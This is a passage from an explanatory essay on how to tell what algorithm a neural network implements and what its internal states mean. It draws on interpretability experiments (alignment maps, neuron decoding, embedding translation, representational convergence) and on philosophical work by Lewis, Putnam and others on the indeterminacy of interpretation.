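| Linear | follows the model's own accuracy, and comes close to perfect only after full training |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training advances |
| Non-linear, 4 layters | mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
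| Non-linear, 8 layers | near-perfect throughout, including before training |

High IIA with the most flexible map is about equally likely whether or not the model has learned the task, so it is no evidence that the model uses the algorithm. The simplest map that succeeds is more informative, because it changes with training.

### Linearity as a prior

Researchers who consider only linear maps avoid the theorem. In effect, they give every non-linear encoding a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, whatever the experimental results. The third layer of the equality network has low IIA under linear maps, but it may still encode the variables non-linearly, unless such encodings are impossible.

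A prior of exactly zero for non-linear encodings is hard to defend. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat strings of symbols. The networks used a vector's direction to encode each symbol's identity and its order of magnitude to encode the symbol's position, which is clearly non-linear. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues cite work by the researchers who found that circle as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension. They know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model.

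One argument for preferring linear maps is that a unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it can pick up linearly encoded information in a single step. The map in the theorem has no such connection with what later layers do. But several layers together can also use non-linearly encoded information, so this argument doesn't justify ruling out non-linear maps.

Past success seems to offer further support, since researchers have found linear encodings of sentiment, truthfulness, syntax and much else in language models. However, as Geiger and colleagues note, all of this work assumes that any relevant structure is linear. A search that can find only linear encodings provides little evidence of how common they are. Sutter and colleagues raise the same problem. They are inclined to think that Pythia encodes name order linearly, because the success of linear maps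 tracks the model's own accuracy, but they admit they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

Predictions could support the prior better. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which Jing Huang and others located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as questions about prices in a different currency. If variables found with linear maps regularly predicted behaviour better than variables found with other maps, that record would justify the prior, much as the other gates in the bin justified 0.8 for the AND/OR gate. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so they did not make that comparison.

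### Penalties instead of a ban

A less drastic prior makes complex maps improbable without excluding them. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, because a flexible enough probe can memorise the answers even if the network doesn't use them. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed evaluating probes by minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors.

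Applied to alignment maps, this would mean choosing the map M that minimises

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the map and L(D|M) the number needed to describe the data given the map. If a map's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−L(M)), the map with the smallest total also has the highest posterior probability.

Suppose a linear map takes 1,000 bits to describe and its errors on a set of swaps add 300, while a non-linear map takes 5,000 bits and makes no errors. The linear map has the shorter total, at 1,300 bits. With twenty times as many swaps and the same error rate, its total rises to 7,000 bits, and the non-linear map's is shorter. Enough evidence can therefore overcome the penalty for complexity, which would be impossible if the non-linear map had a prior of zero. How much evidence is enough depends on how one counts the bits, and according to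 Sutter and colleagues, the debate over probes never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes a similar test for whether a physical system computes something. An interpretation maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to interventions on the system. It must get the counterfactuals right, and simpler interpretations are better. Millhouse measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the interpretation, and judges this length relative to the complexity of the machine. Under this criterion, implementation is a matter of degree, as Millhouse (2018) explains in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*.

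This should count heavily against the rock's interpretation, which is a list of unrelated physical states. The theorem's map is harder to rule out because a fairly short program could generate it, even though it looks like an enormous table. The program would identify the inputs behind the coordinates, run the algorithm, and search for unused activations that give the right answer. If the program is allowed to run the network, it needs little besides the algorithm. By contrast, a rotation of a layer with 512 units takes about 131,000 numbers to specify. Judged by program length alone, the theorem's map could therefore count as simpler than an ordinary linear one.

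Comparing a map's length with the complexity of the algorithm helps in some cases, because a map that has to contain the whole algorithm then scores poorly. But the algorithm for name order is so short that the rotation would still score worse.

### New inputs and good explanations

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Constructing it requires complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to extreme overfitting. The maps they trained worked on new sentences, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A map that had found a variable for name order should work with any names, so the low IIA counts against the map through the likelihood, without the need for a prior that favors simple or linear maps.

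Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's implication that, if any map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm for its task that meets the assumptions. They agree because the map gives complete control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They deny only that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

One of their examples is a circuit for the equality task. One component computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No component computes whether the second pair matches, but it matches exactly when the two components have the same value. This variable can therefore be recovered with a suitable map, and the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that compares the two pairs. But intervening on the algorithm's variables requires replacing the functions that the components compute, not just setting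 the components' values.

The difference matters for prediction. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child judges whether the items in each pair match and then compares the judgements, we should expect them to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell up from down. An implementation that exists only under a contrived map gives us little reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore think the right class of maps depends on what one wants to predict, and may differ between brains and networks or between tasks.

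They also offer some support for a simplicity prior. Studies suggest that people and neural networks both tend to learn compressible solutions, and some networks replace memorised answers with a general algorithm at about the time they begin to generalise. This is the right kind of evidence for a prior, but it bears mainly on which algorithms networks learn, and less on which maps to use to look for them.

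### From what is computed to what is meant

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, answer Searle by separating interpretation from implementation. They write about consciousness, but the distinction applies more generally. Calling a voltage 1 is a convention, but once engineers have fixed which voltages count as high, the device alone determines whether a high voltage opens a gate or changes a stored value. On their account, a system implements a computation when interventions on its mechanisms make the right differences to later states, regardless of how an observer labels them. *Computation in Context* (2024) defends a position closer to Searle's, that systems compute only relative to a labelling scheme, but adds that there can be non-arbitrary reasons for using a particular scheme.

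Sutter and colleagues' theorem makes it harder to get from causal facts to a single algorithm. The effects of interventions on a network don't depend on the observer, but with a suitable alignment map they fit any algorithm for the task. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that scientists have to choose how to divide a system into variables, but hold that predictions about interventions constrain the choice. Those predictions are all correct under the theorem's maps, so the constraint is too weak unless something else limits the maps. Ma and Kanai also want to use the system's own dynamics to find the right level of detail, for instance by measuring how well interventions distinguish later states. Such a measure wouldn't depend on anyone's labels, but someone would still have to justify using it.

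None of these replies determines whether the electrical gate computes AND or OR. Exchanging 1 and 0 preserves every causal relation, so the accounts of Chalmers and of Ma and Kanai allow both readings. Restricting maps to simple or linear ones does not help either, because pairing high with 1 is no simpler than pairing high with 0. The replies can narrow down a computation's causal structure, but they do not settle what its states are about.

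Geiger and colleagues give meaning to a network's internal states by assuming that its inputs and outputs already have meaning. Suppose the inputs to an equality circuit stand for two shapes and two facial expressions. A state that occurs when the expressions match, and that the circuit uses to get its answer, then represents that they match. Exchanging 1 and 0 inside the circuit no longer matters, because the state means the same thing whether we call the variable "same" and give it the value 1 or call it "different" and give it the value 0.

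To represent something, a state must also be capable of being wrong. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and therefore gives the wrong answer. An algorithm that includes this mistake fits the network better than the correct algorithm does, but if we interpret the network as running it, the network has misrepresented nothing, just as a frog's neuron that means "fly or bee" isn't wrong when it responds to a bee. To say that the network made an error, we have to prefer the correct algorithm despite its worse fit. A simplicity prior could supply that preference, and would then affect what the state means as well as what the network computes. Geiger and colleagues mention that the preference could also be based on the larger system treating the answer as an error and tending to correct it.

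Tests on new inputs also provide evidence about what an internal state represents. If a child can compare facial expressions but fails with arrows, the child's internal state represents at most sameness of expression, not sameness in general. But in all these cases, what the internal states represent depends on what the inputs and outputs represent, and Geiger and colleagues leave open how the inputs and outputs get their content.

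## Reading a neuron's meaning from its relations to other neurons

People usually decide what a network's inputs and outputs mean, for instance that the eighth output of a classifier stands for the digit 7. Lässig asks whether the network's own structure could fix the meaning instead. A string of bits doesn't determine how it should be decoded, but a unit in a network, which Lässig calls a neuron, is related to many other neurons, and these relations might leave only one thing it could represent.

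The proposal comes from research on consciousness. Someone who sees a red square has an experience of a red square, however an observer interprets their brain activity. If the brain state alone determines the experience by representing something, it must represent a red square and nothing else. Structuralists suggest that relations make this possible. Red is more similar to pink than to green, and perhaps an experience is of red because it has the right similarities to experiences of all the other colours. Lässig tested the idea on small image classifiers, without claiming that they are conscious.

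### Ten output neurons in random order

The classifiers recognise handwritten digits. Each has ten output neurons, one per digit, and each output neuron receives 50 weighted connections from the previous layer. Lässig shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out from these weights alone which digit each one stood for.

Lässig compared neurons by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Comparing all ten neurons with one another gives a 10-by-10 table of similarities. Neurons for digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, may have similar weights because they rely on the same features of the image, so each digit could have its own pattern of similarities to the rest.

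Lässig built a reference by averaging the tables of five networks whose neurons were in a known order. For each of ten test networks, a program then tried all 10! = 3,628,800 orders of the neurons and kept the one whose table was closest to the reference. Lässig also trained 1,000 networks by each method, trained a separate decoder network on 800 of them, and tested the decoder on the other 200.

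| Training of the classifier | Correct by matching to the reference | Correct by the learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

Random guessing gives 10%. Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training, here 20% of them, so that the network can't depend on any single one. Networks trained with and without it recognised digits about equally well, but without dropout, many wrong orders fitted the reference almost as well as the right one. Good performance therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's neurons are easy to identify.

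The learned decoder's accuracy fell substantially when it received only the similarities between the neuron in question and the other nine, so the relations among those nine matter too. The architecture matters less, since a reference made from networks with one arrangement of hidden layers also worked well for networks with another.

Lässig repeated the matching with smaller sets of neurons from the dropout networks. With only two neurons, it was right half the time, the rate expected by chance, because the only informative number in their table is the similarity between them, which is the same in either order.

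The last test used the 784 input neurons, which each receive one pixel. A learned decoder used their weights to estimate each pixel's distance from the centre of the image. Its R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, was 0.844 for standard training and 0.695 for dropout. Lässig has no explanation for why dropout helps with digits and hurts with pixels. Distance from the centre is only part of a pixel's position, because pixels at the left and right edges can be equally far out.

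### From accuracy to bits

Lässig uses these accuracies to estimate the representational ambiguity, H(I|R), with the ten digits as the only candidate interpretations. Shuffling makes the digits equally probable for any given neuron, so the initial ambiguity is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. This uniform prior is easy to defend because the experimenter did the shuffling.

Fano's inequality limits how much ambiguity can remain at a given accuracy. Suppose we know which digit the matching assigned to a neuron, and that such assignments are right 38.3% of the time. Our remaining uncertainty has two parts.

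1. We don't know whether the assignment is right. An event with a probability of 0.617 carries −0.617 log₂ 0.617 − 0.383 log₂ 0.383 ≈ 0.96 bits of uncertainty.
2. If it is wrong, which happens 61.7% of the time, nine digits remain. That adds at most 0.617 × log₂ 9 ≈ 1.96 bits.

The total is at most 2.92 bits. Someone who can see all the similarities knows at least as much as someone who sees only the assignment, so the ambiguity given the similarities is also at most 2.92 bits. The reduction, as a share of the original 3.32 bits, is therefore at least

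1 − 2.92/3.32 ≈ 0.122.

The same formula gives 1.000 for dropout networks and 0.001 for untrained networks. These are lower bounds, and they depend on the decoder as well as the network. Using the learned decoder's 75% accuracy for the same dropout networks lowers the bound from 1.000 to 0.52. The bound of 1.000 also assumes that the matching never makes a mistake, which ten test networks can't establish. An accuracy of 99% would give 0.966.

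### Where the names come from

Lässig's reference networks are a collection that someone has already interpreted, and no such collection was available for the XOR networks. Some orders of the neurons fit the collection better than others, so the likelihoods favour those orders and the prior matters little, although the collection's labels came from people.

Suppose someone swapped the labels "3" and "7" in all five reference networks. The program would find the same best order with the same quality of fit, but it would label every 3-neuron a 7-neuron. The similarities show that a neuron in one network has the same role as a certain neuron in the others, but not that the role is to represent threes.

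Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures H(I|R,C), where the context C includes the type of system, its architecture, the dataset and the kind of content to look for. The paper gives several replies to the worry that the result comes mainly from C rather than R.

One argument is that the decoder discovers structure instead of imposing it, which is true of the matching. An arbitrary convention, like the one that turns bits into a JPEG, would not correctly predict the order of neurons in networks it had never been applied to, and the near-chance result for untrained networks confirms that training put the structure there. However, the decoder discovers a correspondence between networks, and the exchange of labels shows that the names are supplied separately.

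Lässig also replies that one can infer the context from the network. A decoder could tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing, with an accuracy of 99.8% for dropout and 84.3% for standard training. If this worked for contexts in general, it would be a strong reply, because

H(I|R) ≤ H(C|R) + H(I|R,C).

In words, the ambiguity without the context can't exceed the uncertainty about the context plus the ambiguity that remains once we know it. By Fano's inequality, if a decoder tells two equally likely datasets apart with 99.8% accuracy, the uncertainty about the context is at most 0.02 bits. But the decoder only had to choose between two datasets, after training on labelled examples of both, so the candidates for C came from outside the network, as the ten digits did.

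A universal decoder, trained on many kinds of networks, would be very useful, but it would still need context because some differences between networks cannot be detected from the weights. Suppose an engineer rearranges the pixels of every digit image in the same random way before training. In Lässig's classifiers, every input neuron connects to every unit in the next layer and starts with random weights, so training treats all pixel positions alike. It produces the same sets of weights with the same probabilities, but attached to different pixels. A decoder that receives the input neurons in shuffled order would therefore report how far each pixel was from the centre before the rearrangement. To decide whether the network had learned from ordinary or rearranged images, a universal decoder would have to rely on how common each kind was among its training examples. That prior is sensible,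 but no measurement of this network's weights could correct it.

### Newman's objection and symmetry

Philosophers met a similar problem in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell held that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and nothing about what the things are like in themselves. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected, and Russell conceded, that this would amount to knowing almost nothing. Any collection with enough things in it has any structure we choose, because we can always define relations that give it that structure.

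To illustrate the objection, we can pair each of ten cities with a different output neuron and call two cities "close" to the degree that their neurons have similar weights. The cities then have exactly the structure of the similarity table. If all we know about the neurons' contents is that those contents have this structure under some relation, the neurons could just as easily represent cities as digits.

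The usual response is to limit which relations count. Lässig does this for the network by choosing cosine similarity. One also has to choose a relation among the contents, such as how alike two digits look, and reject the invented closeness of the cities. That choice is reasonable, but it relies on more than structure, and nothing in the similarity table justifies it.

Even when we agree on the relations, they determine contents only up to symmetry. A symmetry of a table is a reordering that leaves every entry unchanged. If a table has m symmetries, m ways of assigning the contents fit equally well, and any prior that respects the symmetries leaves at least log₂ m bits of ambiguity about the whole assignment. The table for two neurons has two symmetries, which leaves 1 bit. Twelve evenly spaced colours on a wheel have 24 symmetries, because the wheel can be turned to 12 positions with either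 side up, which leaves about 4.6 bits. The AND/OR gate's two readings are tied for the same reason.

The table for the ten digits evidently has no such symmetry, at least with dropout. Whether relations can identify contents in more interesting cases therefore has to be tested, and two lines of research have done so.

### Matching colours without labels

Philosophers have long used colour experience as a test case, asking whether one person's red could be another's green. If colours formed a perfectly even wheel, judgements of similarity could not rule this out.

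*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used similarity ratings for pairs drawn from 93 colours, collected from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings, identifying each colour by a code like those used in web design. They then used a program to find, without using the colour labels, the pairing of colours between two sets of ratings that best preserved the dissimilarities within each. Afterwards, they checked the result against the labels.

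| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation between dissimilarities | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard mathematical model of colour | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB, the mixture of red, green and blue light | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Random matching would identify 1.1% of the colours. The LAB model's correlation is almost as high as GPT-4's, yet its structure identifies hardly any colours. So two sets of relations can be broadly alike without determining which item in one corresponds to which item in the other. Colour-blind people's dissimilarity judgements correlated relatively weakly with those of people with typical vision, although both groups looked at the same colours. This is encouraging for structuralists, because a difference in perception showed up as a difference in structure.

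GPT-4's success shows less about how it represents colour, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing, including writing about colours, and the study compared its answers rather than its activations. The human ratings were averages over groups, and in the University of Tokyo's announcement of a related study, the researchers say they still need to compare individuals. The Institute of Art and Ideas has published an objection to the broader conclusion, *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Matching relations would rule out an exchange of red and green that changes the similarities, but not two people having different experiences with the same similarities. Structuralists and their critics disagree about whether that is possible.

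### Translating text embeddings

Engineers have done something similar with embeddings. A model called an encoder assigns each text a vector, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Different encoders usually give the same text unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without using any examples of the same text encoded by both.

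They gave the translator a million vectors from each encoder, with each encoder's set made from different texts, and trained it to meet several conditions at once, none of which refers to what any vector means. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from the target encoder's own. A vector translated there and back should end up where it started. Translation should also preserve the similarities between vectors.

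In tests with 8,192 texts at a time, the translated vector was usually closest to the target encoder's vector for the same text. This happened 82% to 100% of the time for pairs of encoders whose vectors were unrelated before translation. Success between encoders built on the same underlying model, BERT, shows little about the translation because their original vectors already matched almost perfectly. Accuracy stayed high on tweets for most pairs, but on medical records it fell to 60% for one pair and 1% for another. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

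Once translated, the vectors revealed information about the original texts, such as the topic of an email, and Jha and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this. For interpretability, the result shows that two complex sets of representations can be matched without a single labelled pair. But learning what the representations mean still requires one encoder that people can already interpret. An attacker learns the topic of a translated vector by comparing it with vectors that the second encoder produces from texts the attacker chooses. With two unknown encoders and no texts, the attacker could translate between them perfectly and still learn nothing about the emails.

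### How far separately trained models agree

Jha and colleagues took inspiration from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. If so, any well-understood network could serve as a reference for the rest.

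Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 images and their captions. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and measured the overlap. More capable language models had more overlap with vision models.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that several common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, measured the similarity that remained, and used it as a baseline. After this correction, the apparent convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare whole representations. The representations still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on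 the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of links and compared which items were linked. This large-scale structure also converged after the correction for size, but agreement weakened under stricter requirements on distance. Lässig's matching compares the numerical similarities themselves, so it depends on a kind of agreement that is weaker between very different models than it was between his digit classifiers.

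The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's also depends on the number of items. With about a thousand images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. With millions, it may be a car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same make in a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same type showed no such drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

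They also found that newer language models no longer followed the trend towards more overlap. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovered the trend by using detailed, accurate captions. With these, the correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its overlap with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.26 for one of the collections with short captions. At best, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, well below the figure of about 0.5 between models of the same type.

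Some of the agreement may not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to the models' shared architecture. The effect of size that Gröger and colleagues describe could also contribute. A high score is evidence of shared content only if untrained networks score lower, as they did in Lässig's experiment.

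The most direct evidence of shared content comes from using one model's representations to control another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction of change in a model's activations that does most to make it produce that word. They then fitted a rotation to map these directions from one model to another, using 1,446 words, and tested it on others. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that also processes images, and added it to the activations for a photo of a dog. The second model then identified the animal as an elephant. Rotations also worked between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

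Murphy and Brostow also explain why a rotation is necessary. A layer's coordinates can be changed in any invertible way without affecting the network's output, as long as the next layer undoes the change. A direction in one network's activations therefore means nothing in another's until something connects the two sets of coordinates. In this experiment, the 1,446 matched words connected them. The experiment is good evidence that the models share a structure and use it in similar ways, but the meanings came from the matched words.

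Together, these findings give some support to a prior that favours assigning a new network's representations the contents already found in similar networks. The support is strongest between networks of the same type and for broad categories. It is much weaker for fine distinctions, or when the new network was trained on data unlike that of the networks it is compared with.

### When two models must share a variable

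All of this evidence concerns how much models happen to agree. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when models must agree. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the quantities with a latent, a variable the agent infers rather than observes. Quine's problem arises because identical predictions are compatible with very different latents.

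Suppose X₁ and X₂ are detailed descriptions of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, and Alice's latent is the temperature. The temperature meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once we know the temperature, one portion gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. They prove that Alice's natural latent is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. Alice can calculate the temperature from either X₁ or X₂, so her two results are also independent given Bob's latent. But the results are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. Given Bob's latent, there is therefore only one possible temperature.

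No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other. The proofs also allow for small departures from mediation and redundancy.

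In an earlier post, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, the same two researchers apply the idea to words. Children often learn a word from a few examples. They couldn't do this if they treated every function of what they see as a possible meaning, so they must start with a short list of candidates. The post suggests that natural latents belong on the list, because speakers can only communicate about variables that their listeners also have. This justifies a prior over meanings better than simplicity alone does, at least among agents who need to understand one another.

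The post describes a small test in which a program twice sorted about 150 iris flowers into groups by four measurements, beginning from a different starting point each time. Each flower's group in one run carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing its group in the other run left only 0.22 bits unexplained. The theory's bounds were 0.37 and 0.44 bits, but they assume that both runs make exactly the same predictions about new flowers. The predictions differed, and Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to allow for that.

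The theorem doesn't settle whether Quine's word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". If the two apply in exactly the same situations, each determines the other, so they count as the same variable. That may be enough for most purposes, since no prediction depends on the difference.

A harder problem is that Alice and Bob must already divide what they observe into the same parts. A latent that is natural for one division may not be natural for another. In the iris test, both runs received the same four measurements, and the post concedes that a full theory would have to explain why two agents use the same features, which would probably require another assumption of the same kind. Wentworth is usually willing to assume, without further explanation, that agents agree about what is near what in space and time. That is reasonable for two people in the same room, but less clearly reasonable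 for a language model, whose observations are sequences of text.

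## Lewis's Karl: interpreting a whole agent by rationality and naturalness

Interpretability researchers usually assign meanings to units, circuits or vectors. Philosophers have more often tried to interpret a whole agent, whose beliefs, desires and words have to make sense together. This requirement excludes many interpretations that would be acceptable for a single state on its own.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. The physical facts include the state of every particle in his body, everything that has ever reached his senses, and how he would behave in other circumstances. The task is to work out from these facts alone what Karl believes and wants, and what his sentences mean.

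Lewis wants to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and not another, not how anyone could work out Karl's beliefs in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. If the physical facts leave one of Karl's beliefs open, there is nothing further to discover, so the belief is indeterminate rather than underdetermined by the evidence.

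Donald Davidson, who gave the problem its name, limits his interpreter to behavioural evidence available to someone who doesn't understand the language, such as which sentences a speaker accepts and when. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that such an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. If Karl shouts "Ionlay!" at a lynx, the word may mean "lynx", or it may mean "lion" and Karl may have mistaken the animal. Lewis suspects that Davidson's problem alone is severely indeterminate. He prefers to use all of Karl's behaviour to settle Karl's beliefs and desires before interpreting his language. Lewis's interpreter can also look inside Karl's head, as researchers can look inside a network.

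### Rationalisation and charity

Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation should satisfy as well as possible. Two of them provide most of the constraints on beliefs and desires.

- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Whatever he does should have at least as high an expected utility as his alternatives. An action's expected utility is the value Karl places on each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability he gives it and added up.
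- Charity: Karl should believe and want what he ought to, given the life he has had. This doesn't require him to be right. If his evidence was misleading, he should have the false beliefs that we would have formed from it.

The other four principles concern language. For example, if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should normally want to say it only when one is present.

According to Lewis, all six principles are common-sense platitudes about people, and they define what "belief" and "desire" mean. A state that didn't roughly conform to them wouldn't be a belief. If he is right, the principles don't need support from a collection of people whose minds we have already interpreted, whereas a prior over the XOR circuits needed that kind of support and had none.

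### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam's permutation argument shows how much such principles can leave undetermined. Suppose Tibbles, a cat, is on a mat, and a cherry is on the ground near a tree. We can pair Tibbles with the cherry and the mat with the tree, then reinterpret every word to match.

| Expression | Ordinary meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" | Tibbles | the cherry |
| "cat" | cats | the partners of cats |
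| "mat" | mats | the partners of mats |
| "x is on y" | x is on y | x's partner is on y's partner |

Under the new meanings, "Tibbles is on a mat" is about the cherry and the tree. It is true if the cherry's partner is on the tree's partner. Those partners are Tibbles and the mat, and Tibbles is on the mat, so the sentence is still true. "A mat is on Tibbles" is still false. Words such as "not" and "and" only combine the truth values of simpler sentences, so sentences built with them also keep their truth values. The same is true of sentences with "some" and "every", because each thing has exactly one partner. Every sentence in the language therefore keeps its truth value, although the words for things and their relations all have new meanings.

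In the previous section, a reordering had to leave the table of similarities unchanged. Here any reordering works, because the meanings of the relations can change too. Twenty things, each with a name, therefore allow 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, interpretations.

Considering hypothetical situations doesn't help either. In Putnam's example, "on" keeps its meaning, but the meanings of "cat" and "mat" depend on the situation.

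| Situation | "cat" means | "mat" means |
|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | cherry | tree |
| Some cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cat | mat |
| No cat is on a mat | cherry | quark |

"A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the same possible situations as before. In the last row, it is false under both interpretations, because no cherry is on a quark.

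PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam himself did not accept that reference is so indeterminate. He was arguing against a kind of realism on which even an ideal theory, one that passed every possible test, could be false. If a theory's words mean whatever makes the theory true, and such meanings can always be found in the world, an ideal theory can hardly be false.

Charity doesn't exclude the permuted meanings if it only requires that the sentences Karl accepts be true. In 1974, Lewis thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of individual words open.

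### A cruel Karl and a small universe

Beliefs and desires have deviant interpretations too. Suppose Karl sends money to a distant charity and will never learn what became of it. On a sensible interpretation, he thinks there is a 90% chance that the money will feed children, which he values at +10, and a 10% chance that it will harm them, which he values at −10. Keeping the money has an expected utility of 0, and sending it has

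0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

If we exchange the two outcomes, Karl is 90% confident that the money will harm children, and he values harming them at +10. The expected utility of sending it is still 8, so this cruel Karl also sends the money. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis showed that an interpreter can always make such exchanges between possibilities that are alike in everything Karl observes and does, so rationalisation alone can't rule out the resulting interpretations.

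The philosopher J. R. G. Williams adds an interpretation on which the agent believes the universe is empty outside a bubble, the region the agent can perceive or affect. The agent's actions make as much sense as before, because nothing it will ever see or do depends on what is outside the bubble.

### Natural properties

Lewis's remedy is that some properties are more eligible to be meant than others because they are more natural, meaning they mark real divisions in the world. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would consider much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis applies the same idea to things. A cat called Bruce is a more eligible referent than the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him, because there are abrupt natural differences where Bruce ends.

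According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. The permuted meaning of "on" has a longer definition than the ordinary relation because it is defined by that relation plus a list of partners. But if we started from the permuted meanings, the ordinary relation would have the longer definition. Lewis's measure therefore requires an objectively correct starting vocabulary, which he expects physics to discover.

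Eligibility has to be balanced against fit. Some properties of quarks are more natural than the property of being a cat, but "cat" doesn't refer to any of them, because that interpretation would be a very poor fit with what people say.

Naturalness affects the interpretation of beliefs and desires through charity. It is better to interpret Karl as wanting a long life than as wanting a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. Naturalness also affects which predictions are reasonable. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* presents one view of induction as plausible and compatible with Lewis's work. On this view, someone who knows that all observed Fs are G may infer that the other Fs are G too, provided that F is natural and nothing suggests it is a bad guide. A charitable interpreter then attributes to Karl a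 reasonable prior about the world, which is different from the interpreter's own prior over interpretations of Karl.

Williams (2005) argues that the appeal to naturalness is not ad hoc but has severe limitations. Naturalness may not settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, as in Quine's example. Lewis admits in a footnote to *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

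### "Just more theory"

Putnam replied that any proposed constraint is "just more theory", which needs interpreting too. Suppose we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to a natural kind of animal" to our theory. A permutation can give "refers" and "natural" new meanings that make this sentence true while "cat" refers to cherries. Requiring that cats cause our use of the word doesn't help, because a permutation can also give "cause" a new meaning.

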